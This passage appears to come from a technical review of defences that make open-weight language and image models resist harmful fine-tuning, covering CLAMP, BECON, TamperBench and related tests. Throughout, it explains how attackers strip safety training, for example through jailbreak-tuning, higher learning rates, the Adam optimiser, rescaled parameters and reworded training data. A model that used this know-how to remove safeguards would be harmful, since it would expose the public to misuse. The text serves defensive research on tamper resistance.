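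With LoRA, the score had no clear relation to harm. LoRA training on two of the ordinary datasets also left the Llama model at 1.10, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that degradation is unavoidable. The quartic growth is still a prediction, because none of the reported experiments tracks the loss of safety against training time, and Springer and colleagues found that the coupling γ would take too much computation to calculate.

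### Fisher sharpness and routing

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tracked the Fisher matrix through safety training and then through harmless fine-tuning. They measured the sharpness for each weight matrix as the largest eigenvalue of its Fisher matrix. Safety training lowered sharpness by roughly a factor of 100 in most layers of Llama 3.1 8B, so the trained model's safety loss was unusually flat. The trained model refused every request in the HEx-PHI test.

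Full fine-tuning on 100 ordinary instructions undid this. The model safety-trained on about 10,000 examples then complied with 60% of the harmful requests, and a version safety-trained on only 256 complied with 86%. Choosing instructions whose gradients conflicted least with safety reduced the damage in some tests, but compliance exceeded 50% in all of them.

The curvature changed mainly near the output. In one matrix of the last layer, sharpness for refusals rose 11.2-fold, while most middle layers became even flatter. In a comparison model trained on science questions, sharpness for those questions rose only 1.2-fold in the same place.

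Guo and colleagues conclude that safety training mostly teaches the model to route harmful requests to a refusal, and that fine-tuning disrupts this routing without erasing what the model has learned. Their best evidence is that refusals return easily. After the 100-example runs, ten safety examples brought compliance back to zero. In the model with more safety training, starting the answer with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" cut compliance from 60% to 2% without retraining.

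They also copied the last layer's internal state from the safe model into the damaged one, which restored 97% of the preference for refusing. That state directly determines the next word, so a nearly complete transfer is expected, and the result is weaker evidence about where the damage arose.

The sharpness figures are ambiguous too, because Guo and colleagues compute them from the slopes of the log-probability of a refusal. For a single choice between refusing and complying, with a probability p of refusing, the slope with respect to the score that decides between them is 1 − p. Its square is 0.0001 when p is 0.99 and 0.25 when p is 0.5. Some of the flatness after safety training may therefore reflect confident refusals, and some of the later sharpening may reflect the loss of that confidence. If so, sharpness would partly measure the change in behaviour instead of explaining it.

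Either way, a flat safety loss at release did not protect this model. Cohen and colleagues had already shown that curvature can change greatly during training, and here 100 examples were enough to cause such a change.

Guo and colleagues also tried fine-tuning with LoRA and with ASAM, a variant of SAM. The table shows how many harmful requests the models with more safety training complied with afterwards.

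| Model and method | After 100 examples | After 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, full fine-tuning | 60% | 68% |
| Llama, LoRA | 11% | 31% |
| Llama, ASAM | 42% | 49% |
| Qwen, full fine-tuning | 68% | 58% |
| Qwen, LoRA | 3% | 17% |
| Qwen, ASAM | 25% | 34% |

Both methods reduced the damage, but their protection weakened with more data.

### From harmless fine-tuning to attacks

The failures reported in these two papers also apply to deliberate attacks, because an attacker can use harmless data too. If fine-tuning on 100 ordinary instructions takes a model past φ, then t_φ, the fewest steps any attack needs, is at most the number of steps in that run.

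These successes do not carry over to attacks. Guo and colleagues applied ASAM during the later fine-tuning, so it helps only if the person doing that training chooses to use it. A company adapting a model for its customers might, but an attacker has no reason to. An attacker also has no reason to use only LoRA, and in Springer and colleagues' experiments the Llama model scored 4.89 out of 5 after LoRA training on openly harmful data.

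The quartic law does not describe a direct attack either, because harmful examples can push the parameters into the sensitive directions from the first step. Springer and colleagues show that the loss of safety then grows with the square of training time. If the slope along y in the two-parameter example is 1 from the start, y reaches 0.1 at t = 0.1, and with s = 100 the safety loss is already 0.5, which is 400 times the loss from harmless training at the same moment. Springer and colleagues' advice to estimate γ before fine-tuning may help a careful developer, but a low γ would be little evidence that a model can resist someone training it on harmful data.

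## 2026: plateaus and contracting training paths

A condition number describes curvature at one point, but training soon moves away from that point. Two papers from 2026 try to fix this problem in Zheng and colleagues' definition of immunisation, which is based on the condition number. Sarker and colleagues, who presented their method CLAMP at the computer-vision conference CVPR in June, replace the condition number with a condition on the attacker's whole training path. Nguyen and colleagues, writing in November, keep the condition number and add a requirement on the slope of the harmful loss.

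### Defences that cover only the start of an attack

Sarker and colleagues object that earlier methods shape only the beginning of training. MLAC, IMMA and SOPHON penalise the attacker's progress in the limited number of steps they simulate, and the condition-number method changes the landscape near the released parameters.

Other researchers have made similar complaints. *Model Immunization by Trapping Harmful Finetuning* objects that protection based on the condition number is not guaranteed to last. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, point out that researchers usually test defences for language models against a fixed training budget, but an attacker who holds the weights can train for longer.

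### Steps that keep shrinking

CLAMP is meant to make harmful training contract. Write T(ω) for the parameters that one training step produces from ω. Training is contractive in some region if there is a number c below 1 such that, for any two points ω and ω′ in the region,

‖T(ω) − T(ω′)‖ ≤ c‖ω − ω′‖.

Two attackers who start close together are then even closer after each step. The same inequality holds for consecutive points on one attacker's path, so every step is at most c times as long as the one before. If the next step has length u, all the steps still to come, however many there are, cover a distance of at most

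B = u + cu + c²u + … = u/(1 − c).

A limit on distance gives a limit on progress. Let g be the length of the gradient where the attacker now stands, and let S be the fastest rate at which the slope can change within the distance B. The harmful loss can then fall by at most

gB + ½SB².

Suppose the learning rate is 0.1, g is 0.1 and S is 10, so the next step has length 0.01. If c is 0.9, then B is 0.1 and the loss can fall by at most 0.06. An attacker who has brought the harmful loss down from 8.0 to 7.8 will never get below 7.74, however long they train. If c is 0.99, then B is 1 and the loss can fall by up to 5.1, which is hardly any protection.

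The bound covers attacks of any length, as long as the training path stays in a region where training contracts. It therefore resembles strong resistance in a way that a condition number cannot.

In each round, CLAMP simulates K steps of harmful fine-tuning and adds the observed fall in loss to the bound on any further fall. It then updates the released parameters to reduce this total. A second term penalises a contraction factor above a chosen target, and a third penalises low curvature along the direction in which the attack moves the parameters. A fourth keeps the initial harmful loss high. Without it, CLAMP could reduce the attacker's remaining progress by making the model good at the harmful task in advance. An ordinary training loss preserves the model's intended abilities.

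CLAMP estimates c without computing a Hessian. It moves the parameters a tiny distance in one direction, takes a training step from both the old point and the new one, and compares the gap between the two points before and after the step. But c has to hold in every direction. At a learning rate of 0.1, a training step multiplies the gap by 0.6 in a direction with curvature 4 and by 0.99 in a direction with curvature 0.1. A probe along only the first direction would limit the attacker's travel to 2.5 times the length of the next step, when the true limit is 100 times. The estimate is useful for training a defence, but a few probes in a model with billions of parameters cannot certify the bound.

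### Where a contracting path ends

Training paths also contract when training succeeds. With the loss ½ω² and a learning rate of 0.5, gradient descent starting at ω = 1 moves to 0.5, then 0.25, then 0.125. Each step is half as long as the last, and the path converges to the minimum. Contraction therefore protects a model only if the path ends where the harmful loss is high.

In plain gradient descent, each direction with curvature σ contributes a factor of 1 − ησ, so contraction requires a curvature of at least (1 − c)/η in every direction. A path that contracts all the way therefore settles at a local minimum of the harmful loss, and the defender needs the loss there to be far higher than at the best minimum. *Model Immunization by Trapping Harmful Finetuning* has the same aim and calls such a minimum a trap. Rosati and colleagues had set this option aside because such minima are rare and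 hard to find, and because the randomness of training can carry an attacker out of them. CLAMP partly answers the first objection, since it shapes the loss landscape by training instead of searching for an existing minimum.

The second objection remains, and the learning rate strengthens it. In a valley of curvature 10, any learning rate above 0.2 makes the attacker's steps grow until they leave the valley. Sarker and colleagues' assumptions hold only locally and for the kind of training they simulate.

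Contraction also requires nearly the opposite of the large condition number κ that Zheng and colleagues wanted. At a learning rate of 1/σ_max, the contraction factor c is 1 − 1/κ, so a κ of 1,000 gives a c of 0.999 and a very loose bound. A large κ slows the attacker's progress to the best minimum, whereas a trap leads them quickly to a poor one.

### CLAMP's results

Sarker and colleagues measured immunisation with the similarity gap ratio (SGR), the percentage by which it lowers the attacker's final performance. On classifying the 196 car models that Zheng and colleagues had also used, CLAMP scored 26.4 and the condition-number method 3.4. On sorting pictures by country, the scores were 15.6 and 9.5. For an image generator, CLAMP scored 26.7 and IMMA 4.6.

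The comparison over time bears more directly on their argument. Between the 10th and the 50th epoch on the car pictures, the condition-number method's SGR fell from 7.9 to 1.6, while CLAMP's fell from 29.4 to 24.5. On the image generator, CLAMP's score rose from 25.2 to 28.6 between an early and a late checkpoint. The theory predicts protection that lasts this long, and it is a real improvement on the condition-number method's protection, which had almost disappeared by the 50th epoch.

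However, an SGR of 24.5 means that the attacker still reaches about three quarters of the original model's accuracy after the same attack. CLAMP kept the gap stable but not large, and a stable gap satisfies strong resistance only if the remaining performance is below φ. The protected generator's pictures were often variants of noise, so part of the generator result is a collapse of the kind discussed earlier.

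CLAMP largely preserved harmless fine-tuning. On harmless classification, the SGR was −2.0 or −0.4, so the immunised models learned slightly better than the originals. On harmless image generation, it was 7.7, compared with 13.9 for IMMA.

The language results are much weaker. On Mistral 7B, CLAMP had a failure rate of 31.8% on harmful tasks, where higher is better for the defender, compared with 29.5% for Booster, an earlier defence for language models. On a one-billion-parameter Llama model, CLAMP scored 26.4% and Booster 25.4%. Li and colleagues later found that changes to the attacker's data, learning rate or starting parameters weaken CLAMP's protection.

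### One step on an ill-conditioned bowl

Nguyen and colleagues object to a different part of the condition-number argument. They agree that training is slow only if κ is large, but argue that a large κ does not guarantee slow training, because the convergence bound is only an upper limit on the remaining distance.

With the Hessian diag(16, 1) and a learning rate of 1/16, one step multiplies the error along the steep direction by 1 − 16/16 = 0 and the error along the shallow direction by 15/16. The condition number κ is 16 wherever the attacker starts, but an error entirely along the steep direction vanishes in one step, while an error entirely along the shallow direction takes 36 steps for the squared distance to fall a hundredfold.

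Most starting points have some error in both directions, but the loss can still fall quickly. With an error of 1 along each, the loss starts at ½(16 + 1) = 8.5. After one step, only the error in the shallow direction is left, and the loss is 0.44. The attacker has removed 95% of the loss but is still 0.94 from the minimum. An attacker who wants a working harmful model rather than the best possible one could stop there.

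The attacker made such progress because the starting point was steep, with a gradient norm of about 16. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that a defender has to control the slope as well as the curvature.

### Theorem 3.3

Their main theorem limits the gap between the harmful loss after t steps and the lowest loss possible, L*. It applies to plain gradient descent on the whole dataset, for a loss whose curvature lies between two positive numbers everywhere, and for learning rates below 2/σ_max. The upper limit on the gap generalises the earlier bound. The lower limit is the new part, because only a lower limit can show that training is slow. If κ is above 2 and the learning rate is not extremely small, it has the form

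gap after t steps ≥ (1 − 1/κ)^(3t) × starting gap − b × G.

G is a weighted sum of the squared gradient lengths along the path, with later steps counting for more, and b is close to the learning rate when κ is large. The first part of the lower limit stays high if κ is large, but the second part subtracts from it wherever the attacker's path has large gradients. A high lower limit therefore needs both a large κ and small gradients.

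As printed, the sum G starts after the first step and omits the gradient at the released parameters. The example above shows that this must be a mistake. With an error of 1 along the steep direction only, the starting loss is 8, and the printed formula implies a loss of at least 6.6 after one step, but the actual loss is 0. Applying the paper's single-step inequality repeatedly gives a sum that includes the first gradient, which is also the one a defender can most easily influence.

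The theorem requires small gradients along the whole training path. For the bowl-shaped loss it assumes, small gradients at the start are enough, because stable gradient descent never increases the gradient's norm. This isn't guaranteed for a real network, where a plateau can end after a few hundred steps and no measurement at θ₀ would show how far it extends.

### How BECON builds a plateau

BECON, the method Nguyen and colleagues derive from the theorem, trains a model to refuse harmful requests while reshaping the harmful loss.

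For the plateau, it computes the harmful gradient and takes a trial step of fixed length ρ straight down the slope. It records how much the harmful loss fell, returns to the original parameters and penalises the fall. For a short step,

fall ≈ ρ × length of the harmful gradient.

If ρ is 0.1 and the loss drops from 6.0 to 5.7, the gradient's norm is about 3. The penalty gives more weight to the examples whose losses changed most. With the paper's settings, an example whose loss changed by 0.6 gets 73% of the weight when paired with one whose loss changed by 0.1.

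BECON also estimates curvature from gradients. It splits a batch of 16 harmful examples into four groups, computes the average gradient for each and squares its length. Nguyen and colleagues approximate the curvature matrix as a sum of products of such gradients, much like the Fisher matrix. Under this approximation, the largest squared length is a lower bound on σ_max, up to a constant, and the smallest is an upper bound on σ_min. BECON raises the largest and lowers the smallest, which should increase κ. To decide how to change the parameters, it compares the gradient at two nearby points, so it doesn't need to store a Hessian.

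The complete objective is

refusal loss + λ₁ × plateau term + λ₂ × smallest − λ₃ × largest,

where "smallest" and "largest" are the squared gradient lengths of the selected groups. Immunising Llama 2 with seven billion parameters took 5.7 hours.

Four groups can show curvature in at most four directions, while training can move the model along millions. The theory also requires gradients computed on answers sampled from the model, but BECON uses the harmful answers in the data. With those answers, the squared gradient lengths measure the attacker's slope as well as the curvature, so one BECON term favours small harmful gradients while another favours a larger one. When Nguyen and colleagues tried sampled answers, the harm scores changed by at most 1.7 points, so the substitution made little practical difference. They also estimated the singular values directly for one small LoRA module in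 a model of 0.6 billion parameters, where σ_min fell and σ_max rose, as intended.

### A small gradient and a high loss

The gradient is also small at the bottom of a valley. A defender who finds a small harmful gradient might therefore have a model that has already learned the harmful task almost perfectly. Nguyen and colleagues answer this with a lemma from their proof:

‖∇L‖²/(2σ_max) ≤ L − L* ≤ ‖∇L‖²/(2σ_min).

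Only the right-hand side could guarantee that the model is close to the harmful optimum, and this bound weakens as σ_min falls. With a gradient of 0.1, the gap is at most 0.005 if σ_min is 1, but it can be as large as 5 if σ_min is 0.001. BECON lowers σ_min, so the gradient can be small at a point where the loss is still far above the optimum.

The inequality allows a large gap but does not prove that there is one. To argue that the gap exists, Nguyen and colleagues rely on the refusal loss, which keeps the model in a region where it declines harmful requests, and on a measurement taken before any attack. A classifier flagged 0.67% of the BECON model's answers to malicious questions as harmful, compared with 0.81% for a model with ordinary safety training. This shows that the model rarely gave harmful answers at release. The harmful loss would have been more direct evidence, since a model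 can refuse a request while assigning a fairly high probability to the harmful answer.

The lemma also shows that the two requirements overlap. If the gap is 5 and the gradient is 0.1, σ_min is at most 0.001. On a bowl, a high plateau therefore makes κ large unless the steepest curvature is also tiny.

### Which part does the work

In the first set of tests, a customer of a fine-tuning service uploads 1,000 examples, a fifth of them harmful and the rest from an ordinary task. The ordinary tasks were school mathematics (GSM8K), judging whether film reviews are positive (SST2) and sorting news articles (AGNEWS). The harm score is the percentage of answers to 699 malicious questions that the classifier flags. These are the scores for Llama 2 after fine-tuning:

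| Safety training | GSM8K | SST2 | AGNEWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 23.94 | 36.29 | 34.57 |
| With the curvature term | 20.13 | 12.49 | 13.59 |
| With the plateau term | 10.40 | 13.07 | 15.93 |
| With both (BECON) | 3.72 | 11.16 | 13.59 |

Nguyen and colleagues base their main ablation on GSM8K, where the results support the theorem well. The curvature term alone barely helped, the plateau term helped a good deal, and using both helped more than the sum of their separate improvements. (A separate comparison in the paper gives 8.92 for the plateau term on GSM8K, so results vary somewhat between runs.) In the other columns, taken from the paper's appendices, the curvature term alone did slightly better than the plateau term on SST2 and AGNEWS, and adding the second term gained between zero and two points. Both terms evidently reduce harm in this setting, but the evidence that each needs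 the other comes mostly from GSM8K.

BECON also did well when the harmful examples came from a different dataset. If a tenth of the uploaded examples were harmful, it scored 2.5 to 3.0, compared with 11.3 to 15.8 for ordinary safety training. This is a useful check on generalisation, although the provider still controls the training.

### Attacks on open weights

In the second set of tests, the attacker trains Llama 2 only on harmful examples, using LoRA and the AdamW optimiser, and chooses the learning rate and the number of epochs. The table shows harm scores at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵. Vaccine is an older defence that trains a model to tolerate disturbances in its internal representations.

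| Epochs | BECON | Booster | Vaccine | RepNoise | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.00 | 1.43 | 1.57 | 13.02 | 42.63 |
| 10 | 3.43 | 2.58 | 8.30 | 16.31 | 50.64 |
| 20 | 27.47 | 24.32 | 30.04 | 15.74 | 54.51 |
| 50 | 50.21 | 48.78 | 55.08 | 43.35 | 55.08 |
| 100 | 52.50 | 51.93 | 59.37 | 55.79 | 54.94 |

A higher learning rate has the same effect as longer training. With five epochs, BECON's score rises from 1.00 at 10⁻⁵ to 34.33 at 5 × 10⁻⁵, 47.93 at 10⁻⁴ and 54.51 at 10⁻³.

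RepNoise has the lower score at 20 and 50 epochs, but each of these results comes from a single run. When Nguyen and colleagues repeated the 20-epoch attack with two more random seeds, RepNoise scored 44.35 and 36.91, which brought its three-run average to 32.33. BECON averaged 25.55 and never exceeded 27.47. An attacker can repeat a run and keep the most harmful model, so BECON's consistency matters more than the averages suggest. Nguyen and colleagues did not repeat the 50-epoch attack, so RepNoise's seven-point lead there still depends on one run.

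The low scores at five epochs may be due in large part to thorough safety training of any kind. Vaccine scores 1.57 here, even though it did no better than ordinary safety training in the fine-tuning-service tests. A row for ordinary safety training would settle this, but the comparison has none. Booster penalises the fall in harmful loss after one step, almost exactly as the plateau term does, and has no curvature term. It beats BECON at every number of epochs in the table except five. At higher learning rates BECON is ahead, but by less than two points. Against open-weight attackers, then, the condition number adds very little to the plateau.

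AdamW may be part of the reason, because it rescales its updates, which makes its steps nearly as long on a plateau as on a slope. Theorem 3.3 covers only plain gradient descent, which a plateau does slow down. The theorem also doesn't cover an attacker who first reparameterises the model, which was enough to undo the flatness of several earlier defences.

Nguyen and colleagues also attacked BECON with full fine-tuning, and the score stayed below 6. That attack used only 100 harmful examples, up to five epochs and learning rates no higher than 10⁻⁵. In a test on unlearned biology knowledge, relearning from 60 texts, again at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, restored accuracy to 63% without BECON's terms and to 36% with them.

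Immunisation made the model moderately less useful to ordinary users. Its accuracy fell by half a percentage point on general knowledge and dropped from 76.3% to 71.7% on school science questions. After both models were fine-tuned on harmless data, the immunised model was better than the original at classifying news but worse at mathematics (16.0% compared with 18.2%).

With an illustrative harmfulness threshold of φ = 10, BECON withstands ten epochs at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ but fails by the twentieth. Weak resistance, however, requires the model to withstand every attack within the budget, and an attacker can raise the learning rate without adding epochs. At 5 × 10⁻⁵ the model fails within five epochs, so it is not weakly resistant even for a five-epoch budget. It cannot be strongly resistant either, and Nguyen and colleagues write that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning rather than preventing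 it.

### Slow loss and safe output

Theorem 3.3 is about the harmful loss, but Nguyen and colleagues evaluate BECON by the answers a model gives. Sarker and colleagues likewise bound a loss and then report accuracy and similarity. Neither paper proves a link between the loss and what it uses for evaluation, and for language models that link can be very weak.

Suppose a harmful answer in the attacker's data is 200 tokens long, and the released model could already write all of it except the opening. The model gives the answer's first token a probability of 0.1 and a refusal's first token 0.9, so it refuses. Training only has to raise the 0.1 to just over 0.5 for the model to comply. This lowers the loss on that token from 2.30 to 0.69, but it lowers the average loss over the 200 tokens by just 0.008. A guarantee that the average loss can never fall by more than 0.06, as in the contraction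 example, would not have prevented this.

The example is artificial but plausible. In the 20-cent experiment, fine-tuning on ten examples seemed to remove the guardrails from behaviour the model already had, which a small change at the start of an answer can do. For a skill the model lacks, the loss has to fall over most of the answer before the output is useful, so a bound on the loss is more informative.

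To derive either kind of resistance in *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* from these theorems, a developer would need a loss level ℓ such that every model the attacker can reach with a harmful loss above ℓ scores at most φ. If the loss provably stayed above ℓ for ever, as a contraction bound might show, the model would be strongly resistant. If it stayed above ℓ for the T steps an attacker can run, the model would be weakly resistant. Sarker and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues work on keeping the loss high, but developers still have to find ℓ by running attacks and examining what the models write.

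## 2026: wider tests of both kinds of definition

In most of the studies so far, researchers tested their own defence against a handful of attacks. Casper and colleagues observe that the risk from an open-weight model depends greatly on how easily people can tamper with it, yet little infrastructure exists for measuring this. Two studies from the second half of 2026 test more widely. One ran thousands of attacks on language models and scored the answers. The other tested four immunisation methods, two of them based on geometric criteria, and varied one aspect of the attack at a time.

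### TamperBench

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight language models with up to eight billion parameters. Five of these, including the TAR model, were versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct that other researchers had defended and released.

Six of the nine attacks fine-tune the model on harmful examples. Three of these are forms of jailbreak-tuning, which combines the examples with wording people use to trick a model into answering. Two more attacks fine-tune on harmless text, to imitate someone weakening the model's safeguards by accident. The last attack does not change the weights, but alters the numbers that the model converts a prompt into.

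A single poor choice of attack settings can make a defence look good, so Hossain and colleagues ran a search of 40 trials for each pair of model and attack. The search varied settings including the learning rate, the number of steps (up to 1,024) and the prompt format. Only the last attack had fixed settings, because one run of it takes seven to eight times as much computation as a fine-tuning run. The main comparison used 6,720 fine-tuning trials, compared with 28 in the original test of TAR.

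The harm measure is StrongREJECT, which runs from 0 to 1. A judge model checks whether the answer is a refusal and, if not, rates how specific and convincing it is. This makes it harder for a model to score highly just by imitating harmful text, as the random networks in the RepNoise experiments did.

At least one attack on each of the 21 models reached a score above 0.74. The undefended models with seven or eight billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. In a smaller test, Qwen3-32B reached 0.86 and Llama 3 70B reached 0.93. With a harmfulness threshold φ of 0.7, none of the 21 models would be even weakly resistant for a budget of 1,024 steps.

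One form of jailbreak-tuning was the most harmful attack on 14 of the models. But blocking it would help a defender little, because the six kinds of harmful fine-tuning had similar average scores, between 0.76 and 0.84.

These scores are lower bounds on what an attacker could achieve. In a side experiment on one Llama model, the best score rose from about 0.63 to about 0.7 when the attack used 3,000 harmful examples instead of 64. Zloczower and colleagues say a tester should double the length of an attack and confirm that it succeeds no more often, a stricter check borrowed from research on inputs that fool neural networks. They add that few realistic attackers can run 100 steps but not 1,000.

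A different framework, *TamperTest*, measures safety and general ability throughout a fine-tuning run and summarises the results as a "tamper resistance integral". Measuring the whole run helps to locate t_φ, the step at which harm first exceeds the threshold φ, but the integral alone may not show it. For example, a harm score that stays at 0.3 has the same integral as one that is 0 for half the run and 0.6 for the rest, but if φ is 0.5, only the second model exceeds the threshold.

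### The capability rule

TamperBench counts an attack only if the model keeps most of its general ability. The measure g is accuracy on 560 questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam with ten options per question. The rule is

g(attacked model) ≥ 0.9 × g(model before the attack).

An undefended Llama 3 8B Instruct scores about 45%, so an attacked copy has to score at least 40.5%. This requirement is a concrete version of the test proposed earlier for defences that rely on collapse, in which an attack succeeds only if harm exceeds φ and ability stays at or above γ.

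Without the rule, the search can select badly damaged models. Full fine-tuning of Qwen3-8B for the highest harm score alone cut its MMLU-Pro accuracy from 59% to 18%, where guessing gives 10%. The model still scored as very harmful on StrongREJECT, but it would probably have been of little use to a criminal.

The rule also has weaknesses. The search looks for the most harmful settings and only afterwards discards the runs that break the rule, so it may miss a good attack that a search using both criteria would find. MMLU-Pro is also an imperfect stand-in for the abilities an attacker needs. When it fell by at least 10%, scores for mathematics, conversation, following instructions and one of the coding tests usually fell as far. But scores on LAB-Bench, a test of biology research skills, showed no correlation with MMLU-Pro, so a developer worried about biological weapons would need a different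 g.

The third weakness is that the rule compares each attacked model with its own score before the attack. The released TAR model scores only 18% on MMLU-Pro, so an attacked copy needs about 16% to pass. TamperBench counts the attack on TAR as successful, with a worst-case harm score of 0.76, compared with 0.88 for the undefended model. If γ were fixed at 40%, the attack would fail unless it also restored most of the model's lost ability. TAR would then look resistant, but it would fail the stability condition before any attack.

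Small models raise a similar difficulty. After the malicious attacks, the smallest Qwen base model, with 0.6 billion parameters, had an average harm score of 0.76, compared with 0.84 for the eight-billion-parameter version. Both refused about equally often. The small model scored lower mainly because its harmful answers were of poorer quality, which can't be credited to its safety training.

### Defended models in TamperBench

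None of the five released defences prevented harmful fine-tuning. CRL, which trains a model to keep its representations of harmful requests close together, averaged 0.85 under the malicious attacks, the same as the undefended model. It helped against harmless fine-tuning, averaging 0.26 compared with 0.35 for the undefended model. A February 2026 summary on lead author Saad Hossain's page at the research organisation FAR.AI had ranked this type of defence, there called Triplet, as the strongest. The August version of the paper no longer supports that ranking.

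After the malicious attacks, the released TAR model still refused 38% of harmful requests on average, compared with 10% for the undefended model. But its advantage against the most effective attack was small for a model that had lost more than half its exam score.

Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences to three models themselves. On two of the models, four of the defences, including Booster, left the average harm score within 0.04 of the undefended model's. Two others cut Llama's MMLU-Pro accuracy to below 10%, yet its average harm score was still at least 0.70. Some of these failures may come from the reimplementation. For one defence, neither the new code nor the original showed any benefit in their checks, and for another, ordinary fine-tuning on the same data lowered MMLU-Pro accuracy just as much.

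A final experiment shows how much the attack budget matters. The researchers weakened the LoRA attack to at most 64 steps, with only 2% of its data harmful, and tuned the settings of Booster and TAR against it. Booster lowered the harm score of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07, and TAR lowered that of Llama 3 8B Instruct from 0.39 to 0.22. Against the full-strength attack, every version of both defences scored 0.82 or more. Booster could accurately be called resistant at the smaller budget, which resembles the case of a fine-tuning service with a few bad examples in the data, but people who hold the weights are not limited to that budget.

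TamperBench used AdamW for all its fine-tuning. This was a reasonable simplification, since adding two other optimisers to the search did not strengthen a LoRA attack on an undefended Llama model. But it remains unclear whether a defence that works by making training difficult for one optimiser would also resist attacks that use another.

### Changing one part of the attack

Li and colleagues tested four methods against their requirement that no feasible attack produce a useful harmful model: IMMA, MIMA (which extends IMMA to several concepts at once), CLAMP, and Zheng and colleagues' condition-number method. Li and colleagues began with the attack from each original study, then varied the harmful data, training settings or starting parameters.

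They made the same change when attacking the original model, so the two attackers being compared differ only in the model they start from. The similarity gap ratio (SGR) is the percentage by which immunisation lowers the attacker's result. The table gives the SGR for image generators immunised against the style of the painter Thomas Kinkade.

| Attack | IMMA | CLAMP |
|---|---|---|
| As in the original studies | 18.43 | 30.52 |
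| Other pictures in the same style | 11.35 | 19.96 |
| Other captions | 9.13 | 24.32 |
| Several data changes together | 6.23 | 14.23 |
| Learning rate ten times as high | 0.75 | 8.76 |
| Rescaled starting parameters | 4.81 | 7.01 |

The pattern was similar for four other artists, but the size of the effect varied. For Kelly McKernan's style, the combined data changes lowered IMMA's score from 23.57 to −1.53, so the attacker did slightly better with the immunised model than with the original. CLAMP's score fell only from 37.18 to 31.92. MIMA averaged 20.77 under the original attack and −5.30 at the higher learning rate.

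SGR could fall because the change weakens the attack on the original model. Li and colleagues checked this, and it explains little of the result. At the higher learning rate, the similarity that attackers reached fell by 0.009 on average with the original model, but rose by 0.100 with models immunised by IMMA and by 0.127 with those immunised by CLAMP.

Captions matter because the immunised image models had learned to respond to a name. Li and colleagues found that immunisation amplified the protected artist's name 58 to 111 times inside the network, but other artists' names only 11 to 15 times. Much of the protection therefore depended on the name, although it was meant to protect a style. Under the 2024 conditions, this is a failure of in-domain generalisation.

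### Data and the condition number

The condition-number method depends on the data differently, because the defender must guess the attacker's inputs, which determine K in the Hessian θᵀKθ.

Li and colleagues tested a poor guess of the attacker's data by giving the defender synthetic pictures generated from the class names, while the attacker used real photographs. The SGR fell from 35.58 to 6.45 on VMMRdb-196, a set of photographs of 196 vehicle makes and models, and from 5.61 to −4.98 on photographs of flowers.

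They also let the attacker alter the training pictures by amounts too small to change what the pictures show. To see the effect on geometry, they used the participation ratio,

(σ₁ + σ₂ + …)² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …),

where the σ's are the singular values of the matrix that plays the part of the Hessian. If k directions have equal curvature and the rest have none, the ratio is k. In the earlier worked example, immunisation changed the harmful curvatures from 4 and 1 to 16 and 1, which lowers the ratio from 1.47 to 1.12. On the flower pictures, immunisation lowered it from 2.26 to 1.39, and the altered pictures brought it back to 2.11. The SGR fell to −1.43. On the vehicle photographs the ratio recovered only about half of its fall, and an SGR of 26.55 remained.

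### One optimiser

Li and colleagues also attacked the condition-number method using Adam, which gives each parameter its own step size, instead of the usual small-batch gradient descent. The SGR on VMMRdb-196 fell from 35.58 to 10.09.

The accuracies behind these ratios are even less favourable to the defence. With gradient descent, the attacker averaged 11.7% on the original network and 7.8% on the immunised one, but with Adam it averaged 15.6% on the immunised one. Changing the optimiser therefore more than offset the immunisation, as it did on the other three tasks (car models, food and flowers). If φ had been 10%, the immunised network would have passed a test that used gradient descent but failed one that used Adam.

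None of this contradicts the theory, which does not cover Adam. Some protection remained, perhaps because the steep and shallow directions do not line up with individual parameters, so Adam's separate step size for each parameter cannot fully even them out. But an attacker can choose the optimiser, and Definition 3.1 contains no condition that holds for every optimiser.

### One way of writing the parameters

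In the last row of the table, the attacker rescales some of the weights before training, in a way that leaves the model's outputs unchanged. This lowered the SGR for both methods and all five artists.

A single parameter shows how rescaling can defeat a contraction condition of the kind CLAMP uses. Suppose the attacker is in a valley with the loss ½σω². With η = 0.1 and σ = 4, the usual factor 1 − ησ is 0.6, and the attacker stays trapped. Now write ω as aψ and train ψ instead. The curvature along ψ is a²σ, so the factor becomes

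1 − ηa²σ.

With a = 3 this is −2.6. The steps grow and the attacker leaves the valley, although the rescaled model started out computing the same function. Rescaling by a has the same effect here as multiplying the learning rate by a², which may be why the two changes weakened CLAMP to a similar degree.

Rescaling works somewhat differently with LoRA, because the attacker trains an added correction. It makes a correction of a given size act more strongly through some weight matrices and less strongly through others. Rescaling hardly affected the attack on the original image generator, slightly lowering similarity, but it raised similarity for the immunised generators. The protection evidently depended on the particular parameters the defender had released.

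Rescaling can also make a model look more resistant than it is. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) examines the idea behind filtering training data, that a model with no information about harmful material must be hard to train on it. The paper compares this information with recovery time, which is how long a specified attack takes. A function-preserving reparameterisation leaves the information unchanged but can alter the recovery time.

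With the same single parameter, a step on ψ changes ω by

−ηa² × slope.

If a is 0.1, plain gradient descent moves 100 times more slowly at the same stated learning rate. With many parameters, a matrix A replaces a, and the gradient is multiplied by AAᵀ, which is called a preconditioner.

The October 2026 paper then applies this to *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues' study of filtered training data. Changing the unfiltered model's parameterisation took little compute and reproduced the filtered model's apparent resistance. The paper concludes that filtering may have little or no effect on tamper resistance after accounting for parameterisation.

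The experiment is strong evidence against treating a long recovery time as proof that a model lacks the knowledge, since a model trained on the material could recover just as slowly. It is weaker evidence that filtering achieves nothing, because slowing down the unfiltered model does not show that the filtered one can be sped up to match it. O'Brien and colleagues also had separate evidence that the knowledge was missing, since training on unrelated text did not restore the biology knowledge. A fair comparison would use the fastest attack on each model, with the attacker free to choose the parameterisation.

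### Language models and weak baseline attacks

Li and colleagues also tested CLAMP on three language models with between 1.5 and 2 billion parameters. After the ordinary attack, the immunised models gave harmful answers to between 0.6% and 4.8% of test requests, depending on the model and the judge. When the researchers changed the wording of the requests in the attacker's training data but not in the test, the figures rose to between 60% and 82%.

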